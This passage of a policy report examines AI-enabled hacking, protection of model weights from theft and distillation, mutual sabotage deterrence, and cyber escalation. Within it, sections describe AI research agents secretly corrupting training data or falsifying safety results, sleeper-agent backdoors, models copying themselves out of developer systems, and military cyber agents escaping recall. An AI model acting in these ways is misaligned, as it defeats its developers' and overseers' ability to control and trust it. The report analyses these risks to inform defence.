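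Export controls have caused similar trouble before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms exports, added software for breaking into computers to its list. Happe and colleagues recount how the rules obstructed ordinary security work, such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders. After researchers and companies protested, the United States declined to adopt the rules as written, and negotiators narrowed them. The June 2026 directive was even less precise, since it restricted users by nationality and ended up taking tools away from American defenders as well.

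Many small organisations couldn't do much with a hacking model. A clinic with one part-time technician needs a working patch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a way to provide one, in which the model runs inside a security product and the customer receives alerts or suggested patches but can't give the model other instructions. This seems the best arrangement for most defenders, because it gives them much of the model's benefit while sharing little of its offensive ability.

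Poorer countries also benefit when a Glasswing partner repairs software that the whole world uses, but these repairs don't help with programs that only they use. An American company probably wouldn't have put M.E.Doc, the accounting program that spread NotPetya, on its first list of critical software. Giving trusted national security teams early access would help find such gaps, even if they had to work under close monitoring.

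### How long a head start is worth having

Each extra month of restriction lets the chosen defenders repair more flaws before attackers get a similar model, but it also leaves everyone else without help. Defenders usually make the easiest and most important repairs first, so the benefit shrinks over time while the disadvantage to everyone else continues.

In an example with invented numbers, the chosen defenders fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each month, and each month of restriction harms excluded defenders as much as leaving 4% of the original flaws open. Restriction is then worthwhile until monthly repairs fall below 4% of the original number of flaws.

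| Remaining flaws fixed each month | Best length of head start | Original flaws still open at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 100% |
| 10% | 9 months | 39% |
| 20% | 8 months | 17% |

When repairs are very slow, the downsides of the defenders' head start outweigh its benefits even in the first month. A long head start is also unnecessary if repairs are very fast. If an open-weight model catches up after six months, the head start ends then, even if the developer wanted it to last longer.

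The most important evidence is therefore how quickly patches reach the machines that need them. In about seven months, open-source maintainers patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported, or roughly 2% a month, which is the worst row of the table. That figure is too pessimistic for Glasswing as a whole, because many reports were recent and it excludes the partners' own repairs. Anthropic could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing monthly counts of the serious flaws its partners found, those they fixed, and those for which they installed patches.

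Researchers should also find out whether attackers would have discovered the flaws that Glasswing partners found. They could have each new open-weight model search the April 2026 versions of the same programs, on a criminal gang's budget. If the model finds most of the flaws, the early repairs fixed problems that attackers would soon have used. If it finds few, attackers are further behind than the benchmarks suggest, and defenders have more time.

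The harm to excluded defenders is harder to estimate, but researchers could use the waiting list to measure it. Anthropic already receives more applications for Red Team Access than it can review. If it admitted equally qualified applicants in random order, researchers could compare how many serious flaws the early and late groups fixed, and how many break-ins they suffered, over the next few months. If the early group did much better, that would be a reason to open access sooner, unless its accounts were also used in attacks.

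## How can AI developers be protected from theft and sabotage?

AI developers can make theft slower and easier to notice, but they probably can't yet keep out the most capable intelligence services. Gekker and colleagues estimate that keeping them out would take at least five years and active help from a government. In the meantime, a government could try to deter other states from attacking, though the best-known proposal for this depends on leaving AI projects open to sabotage.

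States have good reason to attack AI developers, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and stealing a finished one costs far less. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted consistently reported that states were already targeting American AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group, however, saw no direct attacks on the most advanced models in 2025 by the state groups it tracks. This is only mildly reassuring, because Google may have missed some attacks.

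In one theft that became public, a Google engineer stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including designs for custom hardware, for the benefit of China. American prosecutors later won a conviction.

### Copying the weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights gets all of its capabilities and can remove its safeguards by retraining it on relatively few examples. RAND's 2024 report on model weights lists 38 ways to steal them. A background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 meeting gives examples ranging from coercing an employee to breaking into a data centre and taking the hardware.

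If a stolen model can do AI research, the thief could also use it to develop a stronger successor without first hiring a team of researchers. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) considers this risk. Such a model might even copy itself out of the developer's computers, so the paper calls for security that stops AI systems as well as people.

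In their view, developers should have this security before AI agents become able to develop catastrophic abilities within about a year, with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power that a leading developer uses for training. They define catastrophic abilities as those sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They call the routes to such rapid improvement speculative. Only a large state could hope to obtain computing power near that limit, so a model could cross this threshold and still be of limited use to a criminal gang.

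### Imitating a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. Developers use this method, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. They had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Each account averaged only about 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer might reach alone, so a developer has to compare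 many accounts to see the pattern.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including these three, of imitating American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies called this the core of the companies' development strategy and said that Chinese leaders tacitly encouraged it but did not direct it. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral technique. CyberScoop also points out that AI companies themselves face lawsuits for training on copyrighted work.

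The imitator gains useful abilities cheaply, but only those that appear in the original model's answers. Anthropic mainly worries that the resulting models will lack safeguards against hacking and weapons work, and that some companies will release them as open-weight models. The concern is reasonable, but an imitator could add its own safeguards, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that models built this way may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

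Nobody has shown how much hacking ability passes from one model to another in this way. A developer could find out by training two copies of a small model, including answers from its strongest model in only one copy's training data, and comparing how well the two hack. If the difference is small, imitation is mostly a commercial problem. If it is large, developers should limit what their models reveal about security work, even to customers who seem harmless.

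### Corrupted training and delayed projects

An attacker who tampers with a model's training could plant a back door, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The Federation's background papers cite Anthropic's experiments on "sleeper agents", which show that a model can contain deceptive behaviour of this kind. Many products now rely on a few models, so one back door could reach thousands of companies and government offices at once.

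The saboteur might also be an AI agent that the developer uses for its own research. Clymer and colleagues describe how such an agent could slip dangerous knowledge or goals into the training data it writes, or falsify the results of a safety experiment.

Developers commonly compute a digital fingerprint of a model's finished weights and compare it each time the model loads. This reveals any later change to the weights, but not whether the training data was already corrupted. To detect that, a developer would also need a record of where the data came from and who changed it. If it found tampering, it might have to repeat an expensive training run.

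An attacker who destroys or delays a project gains time, usually for a rival. Offline backups limit the loss, but they don't replace damaged chips. Sabotage could cause wider harm if the developer skips safety tests to catch up, or if its government retaliates. But delaying a reckless project could also prevent harm, which is the idea behind the mutual sabotage proposal below.

### How secure developers are now

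The experts at the Federation's meeting worried that developers might never notice a theft. Companies often take a long time to detect intrusions, and AI developers have limited visibility into their own systems. Participants thought it unacceptable for a developer to learn of a break-in long afterwards, or from an outsider. Several wanted developers to treat advanced models more like dangerous biological research, and to change their hiring, purchasing and buildings as well as their software.

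AI developers have a weak incentive to improve their security because they pay the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. Competitors that spend less on security can also release products sooner.

These are impressions from one meeting in July 2025, and some developers have probably improved since. An attack by a skilled test team would be better evidence. Gekker and colleagues note that no commercial service can fully imitate the most capable states, so they want government hackers to attack AI developers with permission and then check whether the companies fixed the weaknesses the hackers found. Outsiders would learn more from even a rough published grade for each company than from another survey of experts.

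### RAND's security levels

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that match its five levels of attacker. A developer at SL3 should be able to stop a well-known criminal gang, and one at SL5 should be able to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money. SL5 would take at least five years.

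It is hard to protect AI models from a state that can spend billions of dollars and combine hacking with spies and physical break-ins, as Sella Nevo explains in RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026). A company would need buildings with no connection to outside networks, and help from counterintelligence officers to find employees the state has recruited. A developer that started work on these defenses in early 2026 would finish in 2031 at the earliest, when today's models will be long out of date. So for several more generations of models, the practical aim is to slow theft enough that it can be interrupted.

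Model weights are large files, so limiting outgoing traffic can make them much slower to steal. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in about four and a half hours. If the developer limits all outgoing traffic from the machines that store the weights to one megabit per second, the same copy takes about 185 days. Such a limit suits a research cluster better than a public service, which has to send answers to millions of people. It also doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

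### Hardware that keeps the weights hidden

Developers can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but ordinary computers have to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing protects the weights during this step. They enter an isolated part of the processor, which keeps its memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The hardware sends the developer a signed statement identifying the program running there, and the developer releases the decryption key only if no one has altered the program.

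Amazon, Intel, AMD and Nvidia already sell hardware that can do this, and the largest developers have endorsed the approach. But it relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. Its designers also didn't build it to withstand a long attack by a leading state.

A more drastic solution would be a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores the weights and runs the model, with no operating system and only a few permitted commands. It would erase its contents if someone opened it. Gekker and colleagues expect the tamper-resistant parts to take 18 months to four years to develop, and the full device to take longer. Even a perfect module would not stop a competitor from querying the model and using its answers to imitate it.

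| Protection | State of development | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing for running a model | On sale, but without common standards for checking different makers' hardware | Varies with the hardware and model; no agreed benchmark |
| Confidential computing for training across a large cluster | Still immature in mid-2025 | Unknown |
| Secure weight module | Proposed, with key parts yet to reach a prototype | Target of less than 10% |
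| Government-style staff vetting | Long established for secret government work, not for most AI staff | Slower hiring and research |
| Sharing of threat intelligence | Partial and mostly informal | Little direct effect on the model |

A 10% slowdown means buying about 11% more computing to do the same work. That may be acceptable for a government's most sensitive models but expensive for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Engineers could help by measuring the slowdown for several large models on the same hardware, since developers are unlikely to adopt a protection if they can't predict what it will cost.

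### Staff and shared warnings

A technology company's usual background check covers criminal records and past jobs. A government clearance also examines an applicant's debts, foreign contacts and other possible grounds for blackmail. Gekker and colleagues want to adapt parts of the clearance process for people who work with model weights, and repeat the checks over time. They cite North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies.

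Vetting has drawbacks for a field that depends on foreign researchers. A rule that treats having relatives abroad as a security risk could drive away honest people and miss a citizen with gambling debts. Reducing the number of people with access may achieve more. If each employee with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stealing the weights in a given year, a company that gives 1,000 people access has a 63% chance of at least one theft that year. With 50 people, the chance is about 5%. The company could also require a second person to approve any copy, so a thief would need an accomplice.

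Governments can warn developers about spies and hackers that no company could find alone. The White House said in April 2026 that it planned to share intelligence on imitation campaigns, according to Axios, and the September advisory shared some publicly. More detailed warnings are often secret, and few AI staff have the clearance to read them. Companies also hesitate to tell each other about break-ins because of competition law and the risk of lawsuits. Gekker and colleagues propose a dedicated organisation to share this kind of information, like those that banks and power companies already have. Researchers could judge its value by how many developers blocked an attacker because of a warning, and how many days the warning took to arrive.

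### Telling other states what will follow an attack

Gekker and colleagues also want the United States to decide in advance how it would respond if another state stole or sabotaged American AI. The response might include economic sanctions. Officials would write a detailed secret policy and publish a shorter, vaguer version to deter attackers. No government office has the job of preparing such a policy.

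To deter theft, the expected punishment has to outweigh what the thief gains. Suppose a state values a stolen model at $1 billion and expects a 30% chance that the United States will identify and punish it. The punishment would have to cost that state more than $3.3 billion. If better monitoring raised the chance to 60%, a punishment of about $1.7 billion would be enough.

A threat of anything harsher than sanctions may be hard to believe. All major powers spy, and even NotPetya, which did far more visible damage than a theft would, brought Russia mainly public blame, sanctions and an indictment. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that a rigid promise could force a government into a risky response, and that announcing which AI assets matter most would show spies where to look. A modest policy against theft, backed by sanctions that officials are willing to impose, seems more useful than a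 harsher threat.

### The mutual sabotage proposal

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a different kind of deterrence. The only state with superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might be able to dominate every other state, so rivals would sabotage its project before it succeeded. If each state expects this, none should try to gain sole control of superintelligence. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

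A state would escalate sabotage in steps, so that it could signal its objection before doing anything drastic. It might begin by spying, then secretly degrade a rival's training runs, and finally attack data centres physically. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds attacks on the supply of AI chips and suggests that a standoff of this kind may arise by default.

The proposal assumes that rivals can see a dangerous project, reach it, and expect the victim to hold back afterwards. The assumption that rivals can reach the project has the most support. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that large data centres are too big and hot to hide underground easily, that most developers have lax security, and that the best chips come only from a fragile supply chain.

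Projects may become harder to sabotage, though. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that progress in hardware and algorithms will make deterrence temporary, since future projects might need less equipment. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this. They hope the threat of sabotage will remain effective for some years, until states can agree on inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that an older proposal, under which states would bomb a rogue data centre if necessary, similarly assumes there is some stage of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time.

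### Can rivals see what a project is doing?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold warns that a state might miss a breakthrough, or might mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance and attack without reason. Even if a government has only a 5% chance of misreading each of the 20 large projects it watches in a year, it will misread at least one in about 64% of years.

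Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which would frighten rivals with or without their proposal. They are right that spying and fear would exist anyway, but a government that has adopted sabotage as a policy and prepared the tools may respond to a false alarm with sabotage when it would otherwise have used diplomacy.

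Another dispute is about what should trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design the next generation without people. David Abecassis objects that this might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact line, since nobody has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack even though the United States never said precisely what would provoke it to retaliate. The comparison is weak because everyone can see a blackout, whereas AI could gradually go from assisting researchers to replacing them inside one building.

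Researchers could test how well outsiders can tell which AI project is the most dangerous. One team would run several training projects in a real data centre, and another would try to pick it out from satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements. Repeating the exercise with limited inspections would show how many mistakes the inspections prevent. If the second team does little better than guessing, sabotage is too dangerous to use as a routine policy.

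### Would the threat stop anyone?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state loses its project whether it gives up or suffers sabotage, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is worth $1 trillion to a state, the project costs $50 billion, and sabotage succeeds 90% of the time. The state still gains $50 billion on average by going ahead. To deter it, sabotage would have to succeed more than 95% of the time or do the state harm beyond the loss of the project.

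Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a determined state. The state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. This is plausible, but it only supports the claim that the threat would slow a rival down, which is useful but much less than an assurance that nobody will make the attempt.

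In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the nuclear comparison holds, partly because a victim may not know who sabotaged it and retaliation is less certain. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their proposal relies on stopping a project early and needs neither retaliation nor a known culprit. That answers the objection, but a state that loses a $50 billion project might still blame the wrong rival. Research on escalation could examine whether that state would respond with force. *Against racing to AGI* adds that the arrangement works only if every important decision-maker already believes in it.

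The proposal also conflicts with the protections that RAND recommends. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But if a rival's saboteurs can enter a network, so can thieves, including some who want to sell the weights. A developer could reduce the conflict by guarding the weights as closely as possible while leaving the data centre's power supply and buildings exposed, so that a rival could stop the project but not copy it. Governments would still have to convince each other that tighter security for the weights was meant to stop thieves, which would be easier if inspectors could see what the computers were doing without seeing the weights.

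## Could AI-enabled cyberattacks lead to war?

States have launched cyberattacks against each other for more than twenty years, and the attacks have rarely led to armed force. AI weakens some of the reasons for this restraint, mainly by making attacks cheaper, faster and harder to interpret. An ordinary cyberattack still seems unlikely to start a war. The risk is greater when rivals are already close to fighting and one of them finds, or thinks it has found, an intruder in the systems that control its nuclear weapons.

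### The record before AI agents

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It can stay within computer networks, or a cyberattack can lead to armed force.

Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes a database of 433 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2020. Spying made up 61% of them, simple disruption 28%, and more serious damage to systems about 11%. On a severity scale from one to ten, where ten means mass deaths, a few operations reached five or six and none went higher. Victims made concessions in only 2.8% of cases.

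*Cyber Spillover*, in Duck of Minerva, covered 110 cyber incidents from 2001 to 2011. Three were connected to a military dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of force. Only one of the three, Russia's attacks on Georgian websites around the war of August 2008, came before the dispute, and the writers doubt that these attacks caused the war. More recently, Albania considered invoking NATO's promise of collective defence after destructive Iranian cyberattacks, but banned Iranian diplomats instead.

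Escalation within networks is much more common. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (Arfaoui, Engebretson and Harrath, 2026) labels 33 of 54 campaigns from 2007 to 2025 as escalatory. The test is whether a campaign had a real effect, served a state, was linked to a crisis and went on for some time. It does not require armed force, so the result is compatible with the older counts. The 54 campaigns also have good public documentation, so they are probably more serious than average.

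The lack of wars so far is only limited evidence that cyber operations won't cause one. Even if none of the 433 operations started a war, the chance per operation could have been as high as 0.7%, because at that rate 433 operations would still pass without a war about 5% of the time (0.993⁴³³). The true chance is probably far lower, since most of the operations were spying. If it is 1 in 10,000, the chance of war is about 0.2% a year at the historical rate of about 21 known operations a year, and about 2% a year with ten times as many. AI could therefore raise the risk just by increasing the number of attacks, unless governments get used to them.

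### Why states have held back

The simplest explanation for why governments rarely answer cyberattacks with force is that most cyberattacks do limited, temporary damage, so bombing in response would look unreasonable. The public also seems to react less strongly to cyberattacks. Valeriano and Jensen's *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* cites a survey in which Americans were less willing to support armed retaliation for a cyberattack than for other attacks, even when they judged the damage similar.

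Deniability helps prevent escalation because both governments can back down without public embarrassment if neither has to admit what happened. States also hold back because they may lose access they were using to spy if they attack.

Finally, a cyberattack can take the place of a more violent response. Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019) describes such operations as "offramps" that let great powers respond without using their armed forces. Lohn similarly mentions the idea that cyberattacks act as a "pressure release valve". In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off an airstrike and the United States reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems instead. The two countries did not go to war, but nobody can show that the cyberattack was the reason.

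Valeriano and Jensen tested the idea on 400 people, more than half of them students. Each read about a crisis between two nuclear powers and chose a response. Some could choose cyberattacks, and some had reason to think the rival was already using them. Only 20 people initially preferred to escalate.

| Share who initially preferred to de-escalate | Rival seemed to be using cyberattacks | No sign of this |
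|---|---|---|
| Could respond with cyberattacks | 41% | 57% |
| Could not | 44% | 28% |

People who had the option of a cyberattack de-escalated more than those who didn't, but only when the rival did not seem to be using cyberattacks itself. On another measure, the strength of the actions they finally chose, people with the option responded more mildly in both cases. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a cyberattack can substitute for force, but weaker evidence that it calms a conflict in which both sides are already attacking each other's networks.

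### Which of these reasons AI weakens

AI most clearly weakens states' fear of wasting their secret access to a network. If a state's agents can easily find another way in, losing the first matters less, and the state has less reason to save its access for spying. However, real government networks may be much harder to break into than AISI's test networks.

Cyberattacks have done limited damage so far, but that could change if AI agents let a state disrupt many hospitals or power companies at once. After an attack that killed people, the public might be less restrained than surveys suggest.

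AI could either lower or raise the risk of war by making attacks easier to deny. When states and criminals use the same tools, a government can more plausibly deny an attack, and its victim has a better excuse not to retaliate. But the victim may also blame the wrong country.

### Decisions in minutes

AI agents can get deep into a network before a security team has time to discuss a response. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may shorten the time available to respond to threats. In *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, Wilson and Donnelly fear "flash wars", in which automated attacks and defences respond to each other before people can intervene. The idea is still speculative, and much of the paper's technical evidence comes from companies that sell security products.

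A fast attack does not require fast retaliation. Software can disconnect a computer within seconds while the government takes months to decide on a response, as Britain did before publicly blaming Russia for NotPetya. The time pressure becomes dangerous if leaders think they will lose the ability to respond by waiting. It also becomes dangerous if a government lets its software counterattack automatically, since one false alarm could then start an exchange of attacks. Governments could avoid much of this risk by limiting automatic responses to their own networks.

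### Spying that looks like preparation for attack

States often break into foreign networks long before they have a reason to attack, because good access takes time to build. They also do it for defence, to learn what a rival's hackers are planning. The rival sees only an intruder who could later do damage, and may break into the first state's networks in response. Each state can thus make the other feel threatened while trying only to protect itself, a problem the political scientist Ben Buchanan calls the cybersecurity dilemma in his 2016 book of that name.

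The dilemma is worst in a crisis. Acton (2020) warns in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that a nuclear-armed state could mistake spying for an attack on its nuclear deterrent. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) argues that cyber capabilities differ from conventional weapons in ways that create new paths from a great-power crisis to a conventional war.

AI agents probably make it more likely that a state will mistake spying for an attack. They can search many more networks at once, and the same agent can switch from copying files to deleting them. Defenders who use AI will also find more intruders. If defenders search hardest when tension rises, they may discover years of spying in a single week and think an attack is starting.

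An agent's records could sometimes help, since transcripts like those from Vapor Panda's agents might contain the instructions that people gave them. But a government would be unwise to rely on such records in a crisis, because an attacker can plant false instructions.

### Intruders in nuclear command

Nuclear forces depend on satellites and other sensors to warn of an attack, and on communications that carry orders to missiles, submarines and aircraft. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) describes three ways in which a cyberattack on these systems could lead to nuclear use. A state might deliberately strike first because it thinks it can disable its rival's forces, or fears losing control of its own. It might use nuclear weapons because it mistakes an attack on its conventional forces for an attack on its nuclear ones. Or it might put its forces on such high alert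 that a fault or a misunderstood order causes an unintended launch.

The second danger arises because many sensors and command centres serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Suppose one country disables a centre that guides its rival's ships and aircraft. If the same centre also watches for nuclear missiles, the rival may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming.

Schneider is most worried about false data. A large network can lose one sensor without much harm, and a disabled facility may have backups. But if operators find that someone has altered some of their information, they may stop trusting any of it. Software that sorts huge amounts of sensor data is especially exposed, because its users may not understand how it reaches its results.

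Schneider also gives reasons to doubt the worst scenarios. People have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms. Encrypted radio links and protected cables are hard to access, and an attacker needs different methods for different weapons. AI could make those methods easier to develop, but an attacker would still need physical access to a cable.

A hidden intrusion can be dangerous even if nobody discovers it. A state that has secretly found a way to disable its rival's missiles can't reveal this without losing the advantage. The rival still believes that its deterrent works, so both states may think they are strong enough to stand firm. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* lists this incentive to misrepresent the balance of power as a risk, along with confusion and organisational breakdown.

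Maas, Matteucci and Cooke think military AI is much more likely to contribute to a global catastrophe through nuclear weapons than through swarms of autonomous weapons. That seems right because nuclear weapons can already kill millions of people, and an AI system would only have to affect a decision to use them.

### A wargame about hacking nuclear weapons

Researchers can't observe a nuclear crisis on demand, so they study how people behave in wargames. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear state whose equally strong neighbour had taken over a disputed region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

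Some teams had a cyberattack that would probably disable the enemy's nuclear command, and some learned that the enemy had such an attack against their own. Other teams were in both situations or neither.

| What the researchers told the team | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| It could disable the enemy's command | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides could disable the other's command | 38% | 11% |
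| The enemy could disable its command | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side could | 28% | 0% |

At most about ten teams used nuclear weapons, so the difference between 21% and 11% could easily be chance. But all of those teams had the cyberattack, which would happen less than 1% of the time if half of all teams had it and it made no difference.

Teams' confidence in their own cyberattack was therefore more dangerous than their fear of the enemy's. In the second scenario, 82% of teams used the cyberattack when only they had it, and 92% used it when the enemy had one too. Just over 30% of the teams without one still included it in their plans. Of the 43 teams that described a campaign to disable the enemy's nuclear forces, 39 included a cyberattack on nuclear command, often together with air strikes or other conventional attacks.

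Vulnerability mostly made players cautious, but some teams gave junior commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or planned to automate the launch, so that the enemy couldn't prevent retaliation by cutting off their leaders. This makes a deliberate first strike less tempting for the enemy but an accident more likely.

The game probably overstates how often a real government would have such an opportunity. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyberattack stronger than a real one was likely to be. Players also faced no live opponent, and only 16% of them had nuclear expertise. The finding about overconfidence may still apply to AI. A leader whose AI agents succeed in every test might trust them too much against a nuclear command system the agents have never faced.

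CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a more reassuring result. In randomised crisis games in early 2023, a rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the strategy of players with at least ten years of national security experience. But the games tested how players reacted to a rival's use of AI in general, not what they did when they had a powerful cyberattack of their own. AI was also much less capable then.

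### When a private attack looks like a state's

A criminal gang could also cause an interstate crisis by accident. Suppose a country expects its neighbour to invade, and a gang's ransomware stops the country's trains. If the gang used the same tool as the neighbour's hackers, the government might reasonably suspect the neighbour.

Shared tools make this mistake easier. Suppose the neighbour's hackers use a tool in 80% of their attacks and criminals use it in only 4%. If both seemed equally likely to be responsible at first, finding the tool raises the probability that it was the neighbour to 95%. If criminals start using the tool in 60% of their attacks, that probability falls to 57%. An official who still treats the tool as strong evidence of a state attack will be far too confident that the neighbour is responsible.

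Early suspicions about who carried out the European refrigerator attacks in November 2026 were also uncertain, but nobody responded with force. Blaming the wrong country would be more dangerous if the victim already had troops facing that country and little time to investigate.

### Threats and language models

A government might try to prevent a cyberattack by threatening to retaliate. Booth and Reddie (2026) studied such threats in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, using 394 games with 1,090 players. Players first chose an action, then heard any threats from the others, and could change their minds before acting. The researchers could therefore see when a threat had prevented an attack.

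Threats stopped cyberattacks about as often as they stopped conventional attacks, but players made them far less often against cyberattacks. Threatening to retaliate with a cyberattack worked less well than threatening to use nuclear weapons. Booth and Reddie conclude that states are neglecting a useful tool. They may be right, but when a threat fails, the government that made it has to retaliate or lose credibility.

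Governments may also ask AI systems for advice in a crisis. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had five language models run imaginary countries in simulated conflicts. All five showed signs of escalation, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne later reported "sobering" results from simulations in which newer models thought about the situation, predicted the opponent's move and then acted, over many turns.

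War on the Rocks praises the design of Payne's study but objects to sweeping interpretations of it, including the claim that AI in military decision systems will necessarily create new routes to escalation. The objection is sound, because a model may treat the crisis as a story or a game to win, and small changes in its instructions may change its choices. The studies are a good reason not to give current models authority over weapons, but we can't use them to estimate how often a president with an AI adviser would start a war.

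### Cyber weapons that nobody can recall

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) describe a danger that could arise without any state deciding to start a war. A state builds an autonomous agent to attack another country's power, water or fuel supplies, then loses control of it. The agent copies itself to computers around the world, and its makers can't find and stop every copy. Unlike a lost military robot, it doesn't eventually run out of fuel or ammunition.

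Such an agent looks more feasible than it did in 2025. Dubber and Lazar thought AI could already do most parts of an attack individually, and that the main difficulty was getting one system to plan and carry out the whole operation. By late 2026, Google's analysts believed exploit_agent had done this. An agent that can break into a website can't necessarily damage a power grid, although Mythos Preview could already sometimes solve a simulation of industrial controls.

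Dubber and Lazar expect states to build these agents because threatening to wreck essential services is a useful way to apply pressure. But a state that wants concessions must be able to stop the attack when it gets them, so it has a strong reason to keep control of the agent. They also suggest that a small state without nuclear weapons might want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its government. This "dead hand" is more worrying because the agent has to work when nobody is left to recall it.

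It is less clear that a capable agent could spread widely. Large models need expensive chips, which most home computers and routers don't have. Dubber and Lazar propose that an agent could divide its model among many machines, but this would slow it down. If each word fragment had to pass through 20 machines with a delay of 50 milliseconds between them, the model would produce about one fragment per second and take almost 12 days to produce a million. Running several tasks at once would increase its total output. A smaller model could spread more easily, but would probably be a weaker attacker.

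The paper acknowledges these delays and calls them engineering problems. It also notes that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of company networks without anyone noticing in time. But a model split across many machines would have to keep sending data between them, which would give defenders more chances to notice it than a single theft would.

The least tested premise is that an agent could survive a serious attempt to remove it. Models got out of badly configured tests in 2026, but the people running them could still end the tests, so those incidents don't show this. Defenders could also prevent most of the harm without finding every copy if they could protect the power stations and shut down the machines with powerful chips. An agent that kept finding new flaws would be much harder to contain.

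Dubber and Lazar propose three remedies. States should keep such agents from spreading by securing them against leaks and not giving them to proxy groups, and researchers should think carefully before publishing dangerous models. Defenders should learn to detect copying, lure agents into isolated decoys, and feed them false data that disrupts their work. Operators of essential services should separate their networks and keep manual controls and offline records.

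The third remedy is the most valuable because it would help against ordinary attackers even if nobody lost control of a military agent. The second needs testing, since false data might stop one agent but make another behave more erratically. Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban would work, because states could hide violations. But a state could still require its own agents to shut down unless they regularly received a signed instruction to continue.

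### Measuring the risk of escalation better

Historical databases should record how each victim responded as well as what the attacker did. For each incident, researchers could note what the victim thought the intruder wanted, how long the victim took to respond, and whether its armed forces changed their alert level. The databases should include crises that did not escalate, or the data will exaggerate the danger. Comparing attacks with and without AI agents would then show whether victims respond faster or more harshly when agents are involved. Much of this information is secret, so governments may have to release it years later or let approved researchers study it.

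The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames on how AI affects people's decisions. A useful game would present officials with an intrusion and vary whether they had 15 minutes or a day to respond, and whether the intruder was in an office network or a nuclear warning system. It should also have a live opponent. Researchers could borrow the design of Booth and Reddie's game by letting players plan their retaliation, then telling some that the attackers might be criminals and counting how many changed their minds.

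These games would need many more players to measure rare outcomes. Researchers would need about 160 teams in each of two groups, or roughly 1,600 people at five per team, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in nuclear use from 9% to 20% of teams. They could study more common steps, such as nuclear alerts or handing launch authority to junior commanders, with fewer players.

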